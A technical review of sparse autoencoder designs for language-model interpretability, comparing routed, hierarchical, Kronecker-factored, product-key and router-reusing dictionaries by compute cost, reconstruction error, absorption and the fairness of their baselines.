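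The published results fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. Xu and colleagues found that ω always settled at a positive value, which was higher when more experts were active. They interpret the positive values as a sign that the model learns to amplify fine detail. But each expert also gets a smaller weight when more are active, so ω should rise even if it only restores the size of the output.

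Their appendix compares three ways to split the encoder. A learned matrix worked about as well as the average. The identity matrix gave much higher error, perhaps because each latent's encoder vector then loses more of one arbitrary coordinate as ω grows. They don't include the obvious control, an encoder with a single learned multiplier and no split. Another useful test would be to rescale the selected experts' weights to sum to 1. With two or more active experts, the router would still get a gradient from the reconstruction error.

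### Results at 768 scored latents

Xu's FLOP-matched comparison includes three versions of Scale SAE. Like the Switch SAE, each has 24,576 latents and scores 768 of them per activation, but it divides the latents into smaller experts.

| SAE | Experts | Latents per expert | Active experts | Router dot products | Total dot products, relative to TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 1 | 768 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
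| Switch | 32 | 768 | 1 | 32 | 1.04 |
| Scale | 64 | 384 | 2 | 64 | 1.08 |
| Scale | 128 | 192 | 4 | 128 | 1.17 |
| Scale | 256 | 96 | 8 | 256 | 1.33 |

On web text, Scale SAE had lower error than the TopK, Gated and Switch SAEs at every L0 tested. Its error was 37% lower than the next-best baseline's at L0 = 32, 42% lower at 64 and 43% lower at 128. On the biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it had the lowest error in nearly all settings.

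The gains in loss recovered were smaller. On the biomedical questions, TopK did slightly better at an L0 of 4 or less and Scale SAE did better from 8 upward, but Xu and colleagues describe the two as comparable. The large drop in reconstruction error therefore seems to have improved the language model's predictions only a little. Part of the reason may be that loss recovered compresses differences near the top of its scale.

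In an automated interpretability test, Llama 3 received passages that strongly activate a latent and classified new passages by whether they fit the same concept. Scale SAE scored highest at every level of activation strength. Its advantage over TopK is hard to interpret because TopK's 768 latents have to cover everything in web text, so they are likely to be broad. Its advantage over the Switch SAE is better evidence, since both dictionaries have 24,576 latents.

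Xu and colleagues' abstract gives different figures, 24% lower error and 99% less redundancy than existing mixture-of-experts SAEs, but neither appears in the body of the paper or its appendices. The 24% can't refer to web text at an L0 of 32 to 128, where the Switch SAE was no better than TopK, so Scale SAE's advantage over the Switch SAE must be at least 37%. The 24% could be an average over all sparsity levels, since the advantage was smaller at low L0, or it could come from the biomedical questions.

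The 99% reduction in duplicates is harder to explain. Feature Scaling cut the share of latents with a near-copy by more than half at L0 = 16, where its effect was especially large. If it halved the duplicates, activating several experts would have to remove 98% of the rest. In a Switch SAE like Mudide's, where 5 to 10% of latents had a near-copy, a 99% reduction would leave about 12 to 25 such latents out of 24,576.

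That is surprisingly few if the router spreads its load evenly, because any feature present in more than 3% of activations needs latents in several experts. Perhaps the loads were uneven, and a few experts served most of the activations. Or the experts may have learned versions of the common features that differ by more than the 26 degrees the count allows. A breakdown of activations by expert would help distinguish these explanations.

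### How many experts to activate

Xu and colleagues also varied e from 1 to 16. Error fell sharply from e = 1 to e = 2, and the curves for larger values lay close together, so most of the gain came from adding a second expert.

However, the extra expert may not be the only change. In a related analysis in the appendix, the dictionary had 64 experts for every value of e. The runs with different e probably used the same setup, in which case each added expert also added latents to score.

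| Active experts | Latents scored | Share of scored latents that TopK keeps at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 33% |
| 2 | 768 | 17% |
| 4 | 1,536 | 8% |
| 8 | 3,072 | 4% |
| 16 | 6,144 | 2% |

Going from one expert to two would then double the encoder's arithmetic, and some of the improvement could come from having twice as many latents to choose from. The comparison between 2 and 16 experts is more convincing, because eight times as many scored latents bought very little. (The "apples" example also seems to come from this more expensive setup. It has eight active experts and a latent numbered 288, which an expert with 96 latents can't contain.)

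At low L0, the models with 16 active experts did much worse than the others, possibly because their router weights are small. If 16 experts share the weight equally, each latent's contribution shrinks to a sixteenth of its raw value. With k = 2, at most two experts contribute, and no further latents can make up the missing length. Feature Scaling almost entirely fixed the problem. It cut the error of the 16-expert models by an average of 10.9% and raised their loss recovered by 1.75%. At L0 = 2, it raised loss recovered by an average of 4.1%. A simple multiplier on the encoder should also help most at low L0, so the missing control matters here too.

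The cost of extra experts is smaller than Mudide's warning suggests, because the designer can also change their size. With e active experts, the best number of experts rises from $\sqrt{M}$ to $\sqrt{eM}$, and the router and the selected experts together then compute this many dot products:

$$2\sqrt{eM}$$

The minimum number of dot products therefore grows with the square root of e. For M = 24,576, it is 314 with one active expert, 443 with two and 887 with eight. Xu's settings use 832 to 1,024 because they match a dense SAE with 768 latents. Activating two of about 222 experts, each with 111 latents, would need little more than half as many dot products as the 2-of-64 setting. No one seems to have tested whether experts that small still work well in pairs.

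### Do the experts specialise?

Xu and colleagues argue that activating several experts at once makes each of them specialise. Their main evidence is the test with past-tense verbs, which a single-expert router spread fairly evenly across the experts. They ranked the experts from most to least active and plotted the running total of activations, so a steep curve means that a few experts account for most of the activity. The curve was much steeper with several active experts, although less so with 16.

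This fits the idea that a router that chooses several experts can pick one for grammar and another for subject matter, while a router that chooses only one has to sort by a single criterion. But a steep curve could also mean that the same few experts are active on all text. Ruling this out would require a second curve for ordinary words. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) made a similar comparison in toy models with 10 experts and 100 features. Experts that represented more features separately were active less often on arbitrary inputs, but generally far more often when those features were present. Both results are needed to show specialisation.

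The flatter curve at e = 16 is little evidence for or against Xu's suggestion that weaker specialisation explains the poorer performance there. Each verb activates 16 different experts, so the most used one can account for at most 1/16 of the total, or about 6%, compared with 50% when two experts are active. The curve would therefore be flatter at e = 16 even if the experts were perfectly specialised.

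Xu and colleagues also compared decoder vectors. With several active experts, latents were similar within an expert but not across experts. With one active expert, similarity was high both within and across experts. Low similarity between experts is good evidence that they hold different features, but high similarity within an expert could mean either that it covers a coherent topic or that it contains near-copies, like the two latents for Apple. They acknowledge both that pair and the odd mixture in expert 0, which contains both grammatical latents and latents for plants and fruits.

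Xu and colleagues compared pairs of verbs and found that more pairs shared active latents in the models with several active experts. They take this as a sign that similar tokens now use the same latents, but some of the overlap would happen by chance. If a router picked experts at random from 64, two tokens would share at least one expert 6% of the time with two experts active, 23% with four, 68% with eight and over 99% with 16.

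Xu and colleagues interpret changes in the overlap measure differently for different models. In the models with several active experts, Feature Scaling lowered the overlap by an average of 6%, and by 31% at e = 16 and L0 = 2, which they count as greater diversity. In the single-expert models it raised the overlap, which they count as less redundancy. Both interpretations could be right, but the measure isn't strong evidence of improvement if a change in either direction can count as one. The similarity of the decoder vectors is better evidence because it doesn't depend on which experts the router chose.

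### How fair the comparison is

The router's extra computation is a minor problem. With 256 experts, a fair dense baseline would have 1,024 latents instead of 768. A third more latents would lower its error somewhat, but almost certainly not by 40%. With two active experts, the difference is only 8%.

The width of the dense SAE matters much more, since Scale SAE has 32 times as many latents. A 37 to 43% reduction in error over the five doublings from 768 to 24,576 latents is about 9 or 10% per doubling. A dense SAE might improve by as much or more if widened to the same size. Xu and colleagues don't report a dense SAE with 24,576 latents, so their results can't show how much accuracy Scale SAE loses by scoring only 1/32 of its dictionary. The Switch SAE did worse than a TopK SAE of equal width.

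The Switch SAE is a fairer baseline because it has the same total number of latents as Scale SAE and uses nearly the same amount of computation. The large performance gap between them is the strongest evidence that several small experts work better than one larger one. The true size of the gap is uncertain, because Xu's Switch SAE performed worse than Mudide's results suggest it should.

SAEs that do the same amount of arithmetic can also take different amounts of time to run. In a batch of 8,192, each expert receives an average of 256 activations in the Switch SAE and in all three versions of Scale SAE. But with 256 experts, the GPU does eight times as many multiplications on matrices an eighth of the size. If the experts are on separate GPUs, the program may have to send each activation to eight of them, which means sending up to 101 megabytes per batch instead of 12.6. The GPUs must then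 compare their highest scores before any of them can decode, which brings back an exchange that a Switch SAE avoids.

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of Scale SAE or a test of it on a larger language model. The only later design that clearly uses several small dictionaries per token is by Bistras and Johnson, who cite Xu's work but use the language model's own routing decisions. GPT-2 small needs little compute and Xu and colleagues have a public code repository, so a single GPU should be enough to test both a dense baseline of equal width and a version that replaces Feature Scaling with a plain multiplier.

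## Choosing experts by parent features, and building latents from shared parts

In a Switch SAE or a Scale SAE, the router's dot products only decide where an activation goes and don't represent features that a researcher might want to read. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, use the same latents to route activations and represent features. The router of their hierarchical SAE (H-SAE) is itself a TopK SAE with thousands of latents. Each of these parent latents has its own small dictionary of child latents, which the H-SAE scores only when the parent is active.

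### Parents that double as a router

The layout comes from earlier work by Park and colleagues on how language models represent categories. They found that a category such as "dog" has one direction that indicates whether a dog is involved, and a low-dimensional subspace in which each breed has its own point. The vector for "corgi" is the sum of the dog vector and a second vector that sets corgis apart from other dogs.

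For an activation x, let T be the set of the k parents with the highest scores. Parent j has score $z_j$ and decoder vector $d_j$. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in T} \left( z_j\,d_j + \Pi_j^{up}\,\mathrm{SAE}_j(\Pi_j^{down}\,x) \right)$$

The first term is an ordinary TopK reconstruction from the parents. For the second, the matrix $\Pi_j^{down}$ reduces the activation from d numbers to s, where s is 4 if the parent has 16 children. $\mathrm{SAE}_j$ uses those s numbers to score the children, keeps the highest-scoring child and multiplies its decoder vector by its score. $\Pi_j^{up}$ turns the result back into d numbers. The reconstruction of an activation from a text about a corgi would include the dog vector plus a corgi correction. If the dog parent were not in the top k, the H-SAE would not score the breeds.

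Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, collected on Wikipedia articles in many languages. One parent, for marriage, had children for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. Another, for airports, had children for US airports, the word "airport" and airport size.

The H-SAE can train its router without the probability factor used in a Switch SAE, because a parent's score already scales the parent's own contribution. But the child's output is not multiplied by $z_j$, so how well a child performs affects its parent's encoder vector only indirectly, through the remaining error.

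The training loss is

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - \hat{x}_{high}\|^2 + \lambda_1 L_{ortho} + \lambda_2 L_{sparse}$$

Here $\hat{x}_{high}$ is the reconstruction from the parents alone. The loss penalises its error with weight β = 0.1, so that the parents represent meaningful features and don't only select experts. $L_{ortho}$ penalises overlap between one parent's encoder vector and another parent's decoder vector ($\lambda_1$ = 0.1), and $L_{sparse}$ is a small penalty on the latents' values at both levels ($\lambda_2$ = 0.001). The loss has no load-balancing term.

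$L_{ortho}$ was meant to discourage the model from using several parents for one concept. Muchane and colleagues say they don't know whether it does, but it kept dead latents well under 1%. In smaller runs, which they judged by eye, neither penalty seemed necessary for interpretable latents or for the hierarchy.

### What the children add to the arithmetic

The table gives the number of multiplications in one forward pass for 16,384 parents with 16 children each, on Gemma 2 2B, where d = 2,304, k = 32 and s = 4. The formulas are the published compute terms, where $m_{top}$ is the number of parents and $m_{low}$ is the number of children per parent.

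| Step | Formula | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Score all parents | $m_{top}\,d$ | 37,748,736 |
| Add up the active parents' decoder vectors | $k\,d$ | 73,728 |
| Project the activation into k subspaces | $k\,s\,d$ | 294,912 |
| Score the children | $k\,m_{low}\,s$ | 2,048 |
| Decode the children in their subspaces | $k\,m_{low}\,s$ | 2,048 |
| Project back to d numbers | $k\,s\,d$ | 294,912 |

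The last four rows cover the children, which add about 594,000 multiplications, or 1.6%, to the parents' 37.8 million. The children expand the dictionary from 16,384 latents to 278,528. A TopK SAE that wide would take 642 million multiplications per activation.

However, the saving is limited because the H-SAE always scores every parent. It adds detail to an ordinary SAE with almost no extra computation, but it can't reduce the computation that SAE already needs. A Switch SAE of the same total width could run with about 1,060 dot products per activation, while the H-SAE needs 16,384 for the parents alone.

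The cost formula also leaves out the orthogonality penalty, which applies only in training. Computed in the obvious way, it multiplies the whole encoder matrix by the whole decoder matrix at every step. That takes about 620 billion multiplications, or 19 million for each of the 32,512 activations in a batch, some 30 times as many as the children need. (Rearranging the calculation would save about 70% of this.)

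There is very little evidence on running time. Muchane and colleagues mention in an appendix that the H-SAE trained slightly faster than the TopK baseline. They attribute this to the baseline's auxiliary loss for reviving dead latents, which took a lot of memory in their simple implementation, but they did no detailed compute analysis. The timing therefore mostly compares two remedies for dead latents, and we can't infer from it how much faster an H-SAE is than a TopK SAE with the same total number of latents.

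### Comparing constrained children with free latents

At every dictionary size tested, with both 16 and 64 children per parent, the H-SAE explained more variance than the TopK baseline and degraded Gemma's predictions less. Muchane and colleagues call the improvement dramatic, but adding children changes several things at once.

| | TopK SAE | H-SAE | TopK SAE as wide as the H-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
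| Total latents | 16,384 | 278,528 | 278,528 |
| Active latents per activation | 32 | up to 64 | 32 |
| Weights | 75 million | 380 million | 1,283 million |
| Multiplications per activation | 37.8 million | 38.4 million | 642 million |

The most awkward difference is that the H-SAE can have up to twice as many active latents (L0) as the baseline, because each active parent can also activate a child. This would lower the error even without a hierarchy. Raising the baseline's k from 32 to 64 would have added only 0.2% more arithmetic, and that control would be worth running before crediting the hierarchy with the whole gain. The doubling may overstate the H-SAE's advantage, because many active children contribute almost nothing. When Muchane's group trained an H-SAE on the vectors that Gemma uses to predict each token, most of the chosen children had values close to zero.

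A child also contributes much less than an ordinary latent because it can be active only with its parent, has to lie in a subspace of 4 or 8 dimensions, and excludes its siblings. For example, an activation that involves both an engagement and a divorce can use only one of those two children of the marriage parent. In the best-known comparison from the H-SAE experiments, a model with 64 children per parent matched a TopK SAE with a quarter of the compute. The sizes were apparently 8,192 parents and 32,768 ordinary latents. If so, the H-SAE needed about 16 times as many latents and 2.3 times as many weights, and each parent with its 64 children matched four ordinary latents. The tradeoff is still good when compute is limited but memory is not.

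*Digging Deeper* (2026) describes a looser variant, HiSAE, in which the children take the full activation as input and several children of one parent can be active together. With the sizes in the first table, scoring the children directly would take about 1.2 million multiplications, twice as many as the projections require but only 3% as many as the parents require.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compares TopK SAEs and H-SAEs of nearly equal size. The TopK SAEs had 6,144 latents, 64 of them active. The H-SAEs had 361 parents with 16 children each, or 6,137 latents in total, with 32 parents and 32 children active. The activations came from two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, and from image patches inside Gemma 4 E2B, a model that reads both text and images.

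| Activations | Unexplained variance, TopK | Unexplained variance, H-SAE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.110 | 0.115 | 4% |
| DINOv2 | 0.203 | 0.265 | 30% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.192 | 0.217 | 13% |

When both width and L0 are matched, the H-SAE loses its advantage and does worse than the TopK SAE, much as the Switch SAE does in width-matched runs. Its lower accuracy is unsurprising, since by the same compute formula it did less than a quarter of the TopK SAE's arithmetic on CLIP and DINOv2.

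The test may understate what the H-SAE can do. On those two encoders, it trained for 100 passes through the data instead of 30, but its batches were 32 times as large, so it had only about a tenth as many weight updates. It also had only 361 parents. With 32 active at a time, the average parent is active for 9% of images, compared with 0.2% of tokens in a dictionary of 16,384 parents. A latent that is active that often can hardly be as specific as "dog".

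### Absorption

A hierarchy is meant to improve interpretability as well as save compute. As ordinary SAEs get wider, a general latent often stops being active on inputs it should cover because a more specific latent has taken them over, a problem called absorption. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent for female names. If the SAE also has a latent for "Lily", training can write the female-name direction into the Lily latent and leave the general latent off, which saves one of the k active latents. The general latent then covers all female names except Lily, and a researcher who reads it as "female name" will be wrong about Lily with nothing to indicate the error. In the related problem of feature splitting, the SAE learns only the specific latents and never the general one.

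The usual test for absorption trains a linear classifier to identify a token's first letter from its activation, then measures how much of this information a single latent carries and how much other latents carry instead. Muchane and colleagues found less absorption in the H-SAE than in the TopK SAE, and the H-SAE's absorption grew more slowly as the dictionaries got wider.

The architecture explains at least part of this. A child can't replace its parent, because the H-SAE doesn't compute the child unless the parent is active. The pressure to absorb is also weaker, since the child doesn't take one of the k places reserved for parents. Absorption can still happen between two parents.

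Grandien and colleagues found a milder form of the problem that the architecture does not prevent. The parent stays on, but its value doesn't rise with the child's. Stronger evidence of a tennis racket in an image, for example, should also raise the value of the tennis latent. In the H-SAE, the values of parents and children were poorly correlated. A threshold for deciding whether a parent is present could therefore still miss cases where the child is strong.

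Their results on meaning were worse. They rated a latent as more specific the more the images that activate it resemble one another. In nearly every parent–child pair, the child was rated less specific than its parent, the reverse of what a hierarchy requires, and some children had no clear meaning at all. Muchane's examples about marriage and airports look much better, but they were selected from a far larger dictionary trained on text. A systematic rating of the Gemma 2 children would show which result is typical.

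The fact that a child is active only with its parent is no evidence of a shared meaning. Cao and colleagues found a parent latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" that was always active together with a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat". The parent was only faintly active on those political words, and the two had nothing to do with each other. In an H-SAE the design guarantees the overlap for every child, related or not. (The Tree SAE of Cao's group also switches children off when their parent is inactive, but it scores them first, so it saves no arithmetic.)

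Absorption scores need some caution too. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the general quality measures in SAEBench, the standard test suite. Among four variants of one SAE design, with three training seeds each, only 7 of 34 measures could distinguish differences between the variants from noise with confidence, and four of those were plain reconstruction measures. Chanin left out absorption because it diagnoses one specific failure, so we don't know how noisy absorption scores are. A low score means only that a dictionary avoids that failure.

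### The same sentence in four languages

Muchane and colleagues also looked for redundant latents, such as separate latents for English and French full stops. They took 1,000 English passages of 16 to 48 tokens and had Gemini 2.0 Flash translate them into French, Spanish and German. For the last token of each passage, they listed the eight strongest latents, then compared two languages by counting the latents that appeared in only one of their lists. The count is 0 for identical lists and 16 for lists with no latents in common. The last two columns convert this count to the number of shared latents.

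| Languages | Difference, TopK | Difference, H-SAE | Shared out of 8, TopK | Shared out of 8, H-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and French | 9.77 | 8.45 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| English and Spanish | 9.60 | 8.19 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| English and German | 10.94 | 9.37 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| French and Spanish | 7.17 | 5.75 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| French and German | 9.04 | 7.31 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Spanish and German | 9.27 | 7.48 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

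The H-SAE shares 0.7 to 0.9 more latents for every language pair. The gain is consistent but modest, and English and German still share fewer than half of their top latents. Some of the difference comes from the translations, since a German sentence often ends on a different word. The H-SAE may also have moved language-specific detail into the children, which the test would miss if the eight strongest latents are mostly parents.

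### Building 16,384 latents from 8,192 scores

An SAE can also reduce its scoring without choosing experts. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, by Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, presents KronSAE, which computes a smaller set of scores for every activation and builds all its latents by combining those scores in pairs. This is factorisation rather than routing, because the whole encoder runs on every activation.

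KronSAE divides the dictionary into h groups, called heads. Each head computes m "base" scores $u_1, \dots, u_m$ and n "extension" scores $v_1, \dots, v_n$, each with its own encoder vector. Kurochkin's group call these scores pre-latents. Every base then combines with every extension of the same head to give one latent:

$$z_{ij} = \begin{cases} \sqrt{u_i\,v_j} & \text{if } u_i > 0 \text{ and } v_j > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

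The function works like a logical AND, since a latent can be active only if both of its parts are positive. Suppose a head has base scores of 4 and −2 and extension scores of 9 and 1. The first base gives latents of 6 and 2, and the second gives two zeros. The square root keeps the latents on the same scale as the scores, so doubling the strength of an activation doubles the latents instead of quadrupling them.

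With h = 1,024 heads and m = n = 4, each head turns 8 scores into 16 latents, so the whole encoder turns 8,192 scores into 16,384 latents. The saving depends on m and n.

| Bases (m) | Extensions (n) | Latents per head | Scores per head | Scores relative to a TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 17 | 106% |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 10 | 63% |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 16 | 25% |

KronSAE still computes every combined latent. The released code builds the full list of 16,384 values for each activation and then runs TopK over all of them. Combining takes one multiplication and one square root per latent instead of 2,304 multiplications, but it doesn't reduce the memory needed to store the values before selection. The decoder is also no smaller, since each latent keeps its own free decoder vector. Kurochkin and colleagues timed full training steps and found that KronSAE's advantage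 grows with d, as expected, since the saving is all in the d-sized dot products.

### What the pairs cost in accuracy

Kurochkin and colleagues trained KronSAEs and TopK SAEs on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents and the same 250 million tokens for each. They report that KronSAE can cut the encoder's operations by more than 40% while explained variance falls by less than 1%. In one set of runs, a TopK SAE explained 81% to 85% of the variance, so losing one percentage point would raise the unexplained variance by 5 to 7%.

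KronSAE came closest to the TopK SAE when m = 1, but the table shows no savings at that setting. Larger values of m save more but reconstruct slightly worse. For each m, the published curves show the best result from several head shapes. The TopK SAE has no head shape to choose, so the comparison slightly favors KronSAE.

Kurochkin's group say that KronSAE explains about as much variance as strong baselines for the same number of operations. If it only matches them, a TopK SAE with fewer latents should reconstruct about as well for the same arithmetic, and the reason to prefer KronSAE would be the latents themselves. In automated interpretability tests, KronSAE's scores improved relative to the TopK SAE's as m grew.

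On Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents, KronSAE variants also tended to score lower on absorption than the TopK SAE at every L0 from 8 to 64, with about as much feature splitting. Kurochkin and colleagues suggest that the AND rule limits absorption because a latent can't be active when one of its parts is not. Another possible cause is that 8,192 encoder vectors can make fewer fine distinctions than 16,384, and ordinary SAEs also show less absorption when they are narrower. A TopK SAE with 8,192 latents would be a useful control.

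The finished latents were easier to interpret than their parts, which are not parent features in the way that "dog" is a parent of "corgi". One base in Kurochkin's examples responded to three unrelated things: the suffix "-like", compass directions and spiritual matters. Pairing it with an extension for comparisons gave a latent for "-like", an extension for regions gave a latent for directions, and an extension for spiritual concepts gave a latent for spirituality. These pairings act as an AND, in which the extension selects one of the base's meanings. But pairing the same base with a fourth extension, for names and abbreviations, gave a latent for steroids and hormones, which no one would expect from either part.

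Sharing parts also ties the latents of a head together. For any two bases and two extensions with positive scores,

$$z_{11}\,z_{22} = z_{12}\,z_{21}$$

because both sides equal $\sqrt{u_1 u_2 v_1 v_2}$. So if $z_{11}$ and $z_{22}$ are both 6, the other two latents multiply to 36 and at least one of them must be 6 or more. The head can't represent two features that share no parts without also activating a third latent at least as strongly, and that latent may have no business being active. This is a small nuisance in a head of 16 latents, where training can put features that rarely occur together on the diagonal. It should become a serious one in large heads, which are exactly the ones that save the most.

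### A Kronecker encoder inside each expert

Factorisation and routing save arithmetic in different places, so an encoder can use both. Kurochkin and colleagues split the heads of a KronSAE evenly among the 8 experts of a Switch SAE and tested the combined model on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The combined model reconstructed activations about as well as the ordinary Switch SAE in most settings and better in some.

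For 16,384 latents with m = n = 4, each expert has 2,048 latents built from 1,024 scores. Including the router, each activation requires 1,032 dot products, compared with 2,056 for the plain Switch SAE and 16,384 for a dense one. Routing reduces the number about 8-fold and building latents from shared parts nearly halves it again, for a total reduction of almost 16-fold.

The factorisation helps less with many small experts, because it doesn't reduce the router's computation. If 128 experts split the same dictionary, the router needs 128 dot products and each expert has 128 latents. Halving the expert's dot products only reduces the total from 256 to 192. The combination is therefore best suited to a few large experts, which also lose the least to duplicated latents.

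### Product keys

KronSAE's released code forms every pair, but software could skip most low-scoring pairs because the highest latent in a head always combines the highest base with the highest extension. Product-key lookup, an older method, makes full use of this property. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) credits the method to Lample and colleagues (2019), who used it to give language models large memories.

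In an encoder for M latents, the method keeps two lists of $\sqrt{M}$ vectors. The score of latent (i, j) is the sum of two scores, one from entry i of the first list and one from entry j of the second. To find the k best latents, the method finds the k best entries in each list, adds their scores in all $k^2$ combinations and keeps the k highest sums. These are the k highest overall, because if entry i is outside the top k of its list, at least k other entries would give a sum as high or higher with the same j. For a million latents, this takes only 2,000 scores and, with k = 32, 1,024 sums.

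EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried this on transcoders, which have the same kind of sparse code as SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input. The group trained them on three layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model, using 0.3 billion tokens. The product-key versions could have up to four times as many latents as the TopK versions and still train faster. They needed the extra width because they had higher error at equal width. The largest product-key transcoders took longer to train than TopK transcoders with lower error.

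Part of the slowdown came from memory. The decoder still holds a full vector for every latent, and to fit the largest models on one GPU, EleutherAI had to cut the batch from 32 sequences to 2. More data would probably not have improved accuracy, since the training curves suggested that the product-key versions would never catch up. The advantage at moderate sizes wasn't consistent across layers, and the group was unsure whether the method was worth using. The product-key latents did score slightly higher on automated interpretability, in samples of 200 per transcoder.

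A likely reason for the poor accuracy is that each score is a sum of entries from the shared lists, so latents (1, 1) and (2, 2) together always score exactly as much as (1, 2) and (2, 1) together. KronSAE's products obey a similar rule, but it applies only among the 16 or so latents within a head. With a single pair of lists, the rule applies to the entire dictionary, so strong scores for two unrelated features always raise the score of at least one other latent. Using several pairs of lists would loosen the constraint but require computing more scores, and with enough pairs the design would come close to a KronSAE that adds its parts instead of multiplying them. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a test of product-key lookup in a plain SAE.

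## Reusing the router of a mixture-of-experts language model

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, so they already contain a trained router that picks a few experts for each token. Bistras and Johnson use that router to select the SAE dictionaries too, instead of training a new router. They tested the design, called NR-SAE, on one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open Google model that uses about 4 billion of its 25 billion parameters for each token.

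The layer has 128 routed experts, and the router selects eight of them per token. NR-SAE gives each expert its own dictionary, or bank, of 512 latents. For each token, it uses only the banks of the selected experts and keeps up to four latents from each. It therefore scores 8 × 512 = 4,096 of its 65,536 latents and keeps up to 32. Choosing the banks takes no extra computation, because the language model already selects the experts.

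The router stays frozen, so NR-SAE doesn't need the probability factor or the balancing loss that a Switch SAE uses to train its router. But the researcher can't choose the number of experts or balance the amount of data each bank receives.

### Eight expert outputs instead of one activation

A Switch SAE reconstructs a single activation per token. NR-SAE reconstructs eight vectors, the outputs of the selected experts before the model adds them together. If expert i has output $y_i$ and router weight $g_i$, the routed experts together contribute $\sum_i g_i\,y_i$. The bank for expert i approximates only $y_i$:

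$$\hat{y}_i = D_i\,\mathrm{TopK}_4(\mathrm{ReLU}(E_i\,u + b_i))$$

$E_i$ and $D_i$ are the bank's encoder and decoder, and $b_i$ is a set of learned offsets. In the autoencoder, the input u is $y_i$ itself. (The formula leaves out the subtraction of an average that all banks share.)

The explained variance is

$$1 - \frac{\sum \|g_i(y_i - \hat{y}_i)\|^2}{\sum \|g_i(y_i - \bar{y})\|^2}$$

where the sums run over all tokens and their selected experts, and $\bar{y}$ is the average expert output in the training data. The router weights are squared, so an output with weight 0.2 counts four times as much as an equally large one with weight 0.1.

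These scores aren't comparable with the explained variances of Switch SAEs, which reconstruct a different target and usually use far more than four latents per vector. The scores also don't determine how well the eight reconstructions add up to the layer's output, because errors in different outputs can cancel or reinforce one another. If eight errors of equal size point in the same direction, the squared error of the sum is eight times as large as it would be if they were unrelated.

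An advantage of this target is that routing boundaries match changes in which experts the language model uses. In NR-SAE, a bank turns off only when the language model stops using the corresponding expert, whereas a Switch SAE can replace its whole code after a very small change in the activation.

Bistras and Johnson also trained a transcoder version. It takes the input that all the routed experts share and predicts the output of each selected expert, so u is the same vector for all eight banks. This task is harder, but the transcoder describes what an expert computes and not just what it outputs.

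### Three controls

The controls select 32 latents per token, like NR-SAE, but assign the banks differently. Two of the controls assign banks by router rank, so one bank handles the expert the router scored highest for each token, another handles the second-highest, and so on through the eighth.

| Layout | Banks | Latents stored | Latents scored per token | Explained variance, autoencoder | Explained variance, transcoder |
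|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NR-SAE | 128 × 512, by expert | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| Wide rank bank | 8 × 8,192, by rank | 65,536 | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| Candidate-matched rank bank | 8 × 512, by rank | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Randomised identity | 128 × 512, shuffled | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

The wide rank bank has as many latents and weights as NR-SAE, so comparing the two tests whether NR-SAE does better only because its dictionary is large. NR-SAE left 7% less variance unexplained than the wide rank bank in the autoencoder and 13% less in the transcoder, although it scored a sixteenth as many latents. The candidate-matched rank bank scores as many latents as NR-SAE but stores far fewer, so its worse result could come from its smaller dictionary as well as from the missing expert identity.

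Randomised identity keeps NR-SAE's architecture but randomly reassigns the experts to banks for every text sequence, so no bank has a stable expert to learn. In the transcoder, all eight banks also receive the same input, so the input doesn't indicate which of the eight outputs a bank should predict. At best, a bank can predict something like the average of the eight, which explains the very low score of 0.118.

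Lack of data probably accounts for part of the gap in the autoencoder. A shuffled bank and a bank in the candidate-matched control both have to cover every expert's outputs with 512 latents, but the shuffled bank trains on only a sixteenth as many outputs. The candidate-matched control scored 0.071 higher, so perhaps half of NR-SAE's 0.131 lead over randomised identity would disappear with longer training.

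The results were consistent across three training seeds. NR-SAE's worst run beat the best run of every control at each of three checkpoints.

But rank is a poor way to divide a dictionary. Any expert can rank first for one token and fifth for another, so the rank banks may have to learn the same expert's features up to eight times. If the wide rank bank divided its latents evenly, it would have only 64 for each expert at each rank, while NR-SAE has 512 for each expert, whatever its rank. Bistras and Johnson didn't train a single dictionary of 65,536 latents available to every output, which would avoid this duplication and be a more demanding control.

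The wide rank bank also seems undertrained. In the transcoder it scored lower than the candidate-matched version, although it could have matched that version by ignoring most of its latents. All the runs used 10 million tokens, so in each of the three designs with 65,536 latents, the average latent was active at most 4,900 times. In the main GPT-2 runs by Mudide's group, the average was about 2.1 million times at k = 64. Bistras and Johnson say that the comparison measures early sample efficiency and that the wide bank might improve with its own tuning or more training. However, the gap between the wide bank and NR-SAE did not shrink between 5 and 10 million tokens.

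### What an expert's identity gives away

Some of NR-SAE's advantage follows from linear algebra. Each Gemma expert computes 704 hidden values (neurons) and multiplies them by a fixed matrix to produce an output of 2,816 numbers. All its outputs therefore lie in a subspace of at most 704 dimensions, a quarter of the full 2,816. A bank that serves one expert only has to learn directions in that subspace, while a rank bank has to cover the subspaces of all 128 experts.

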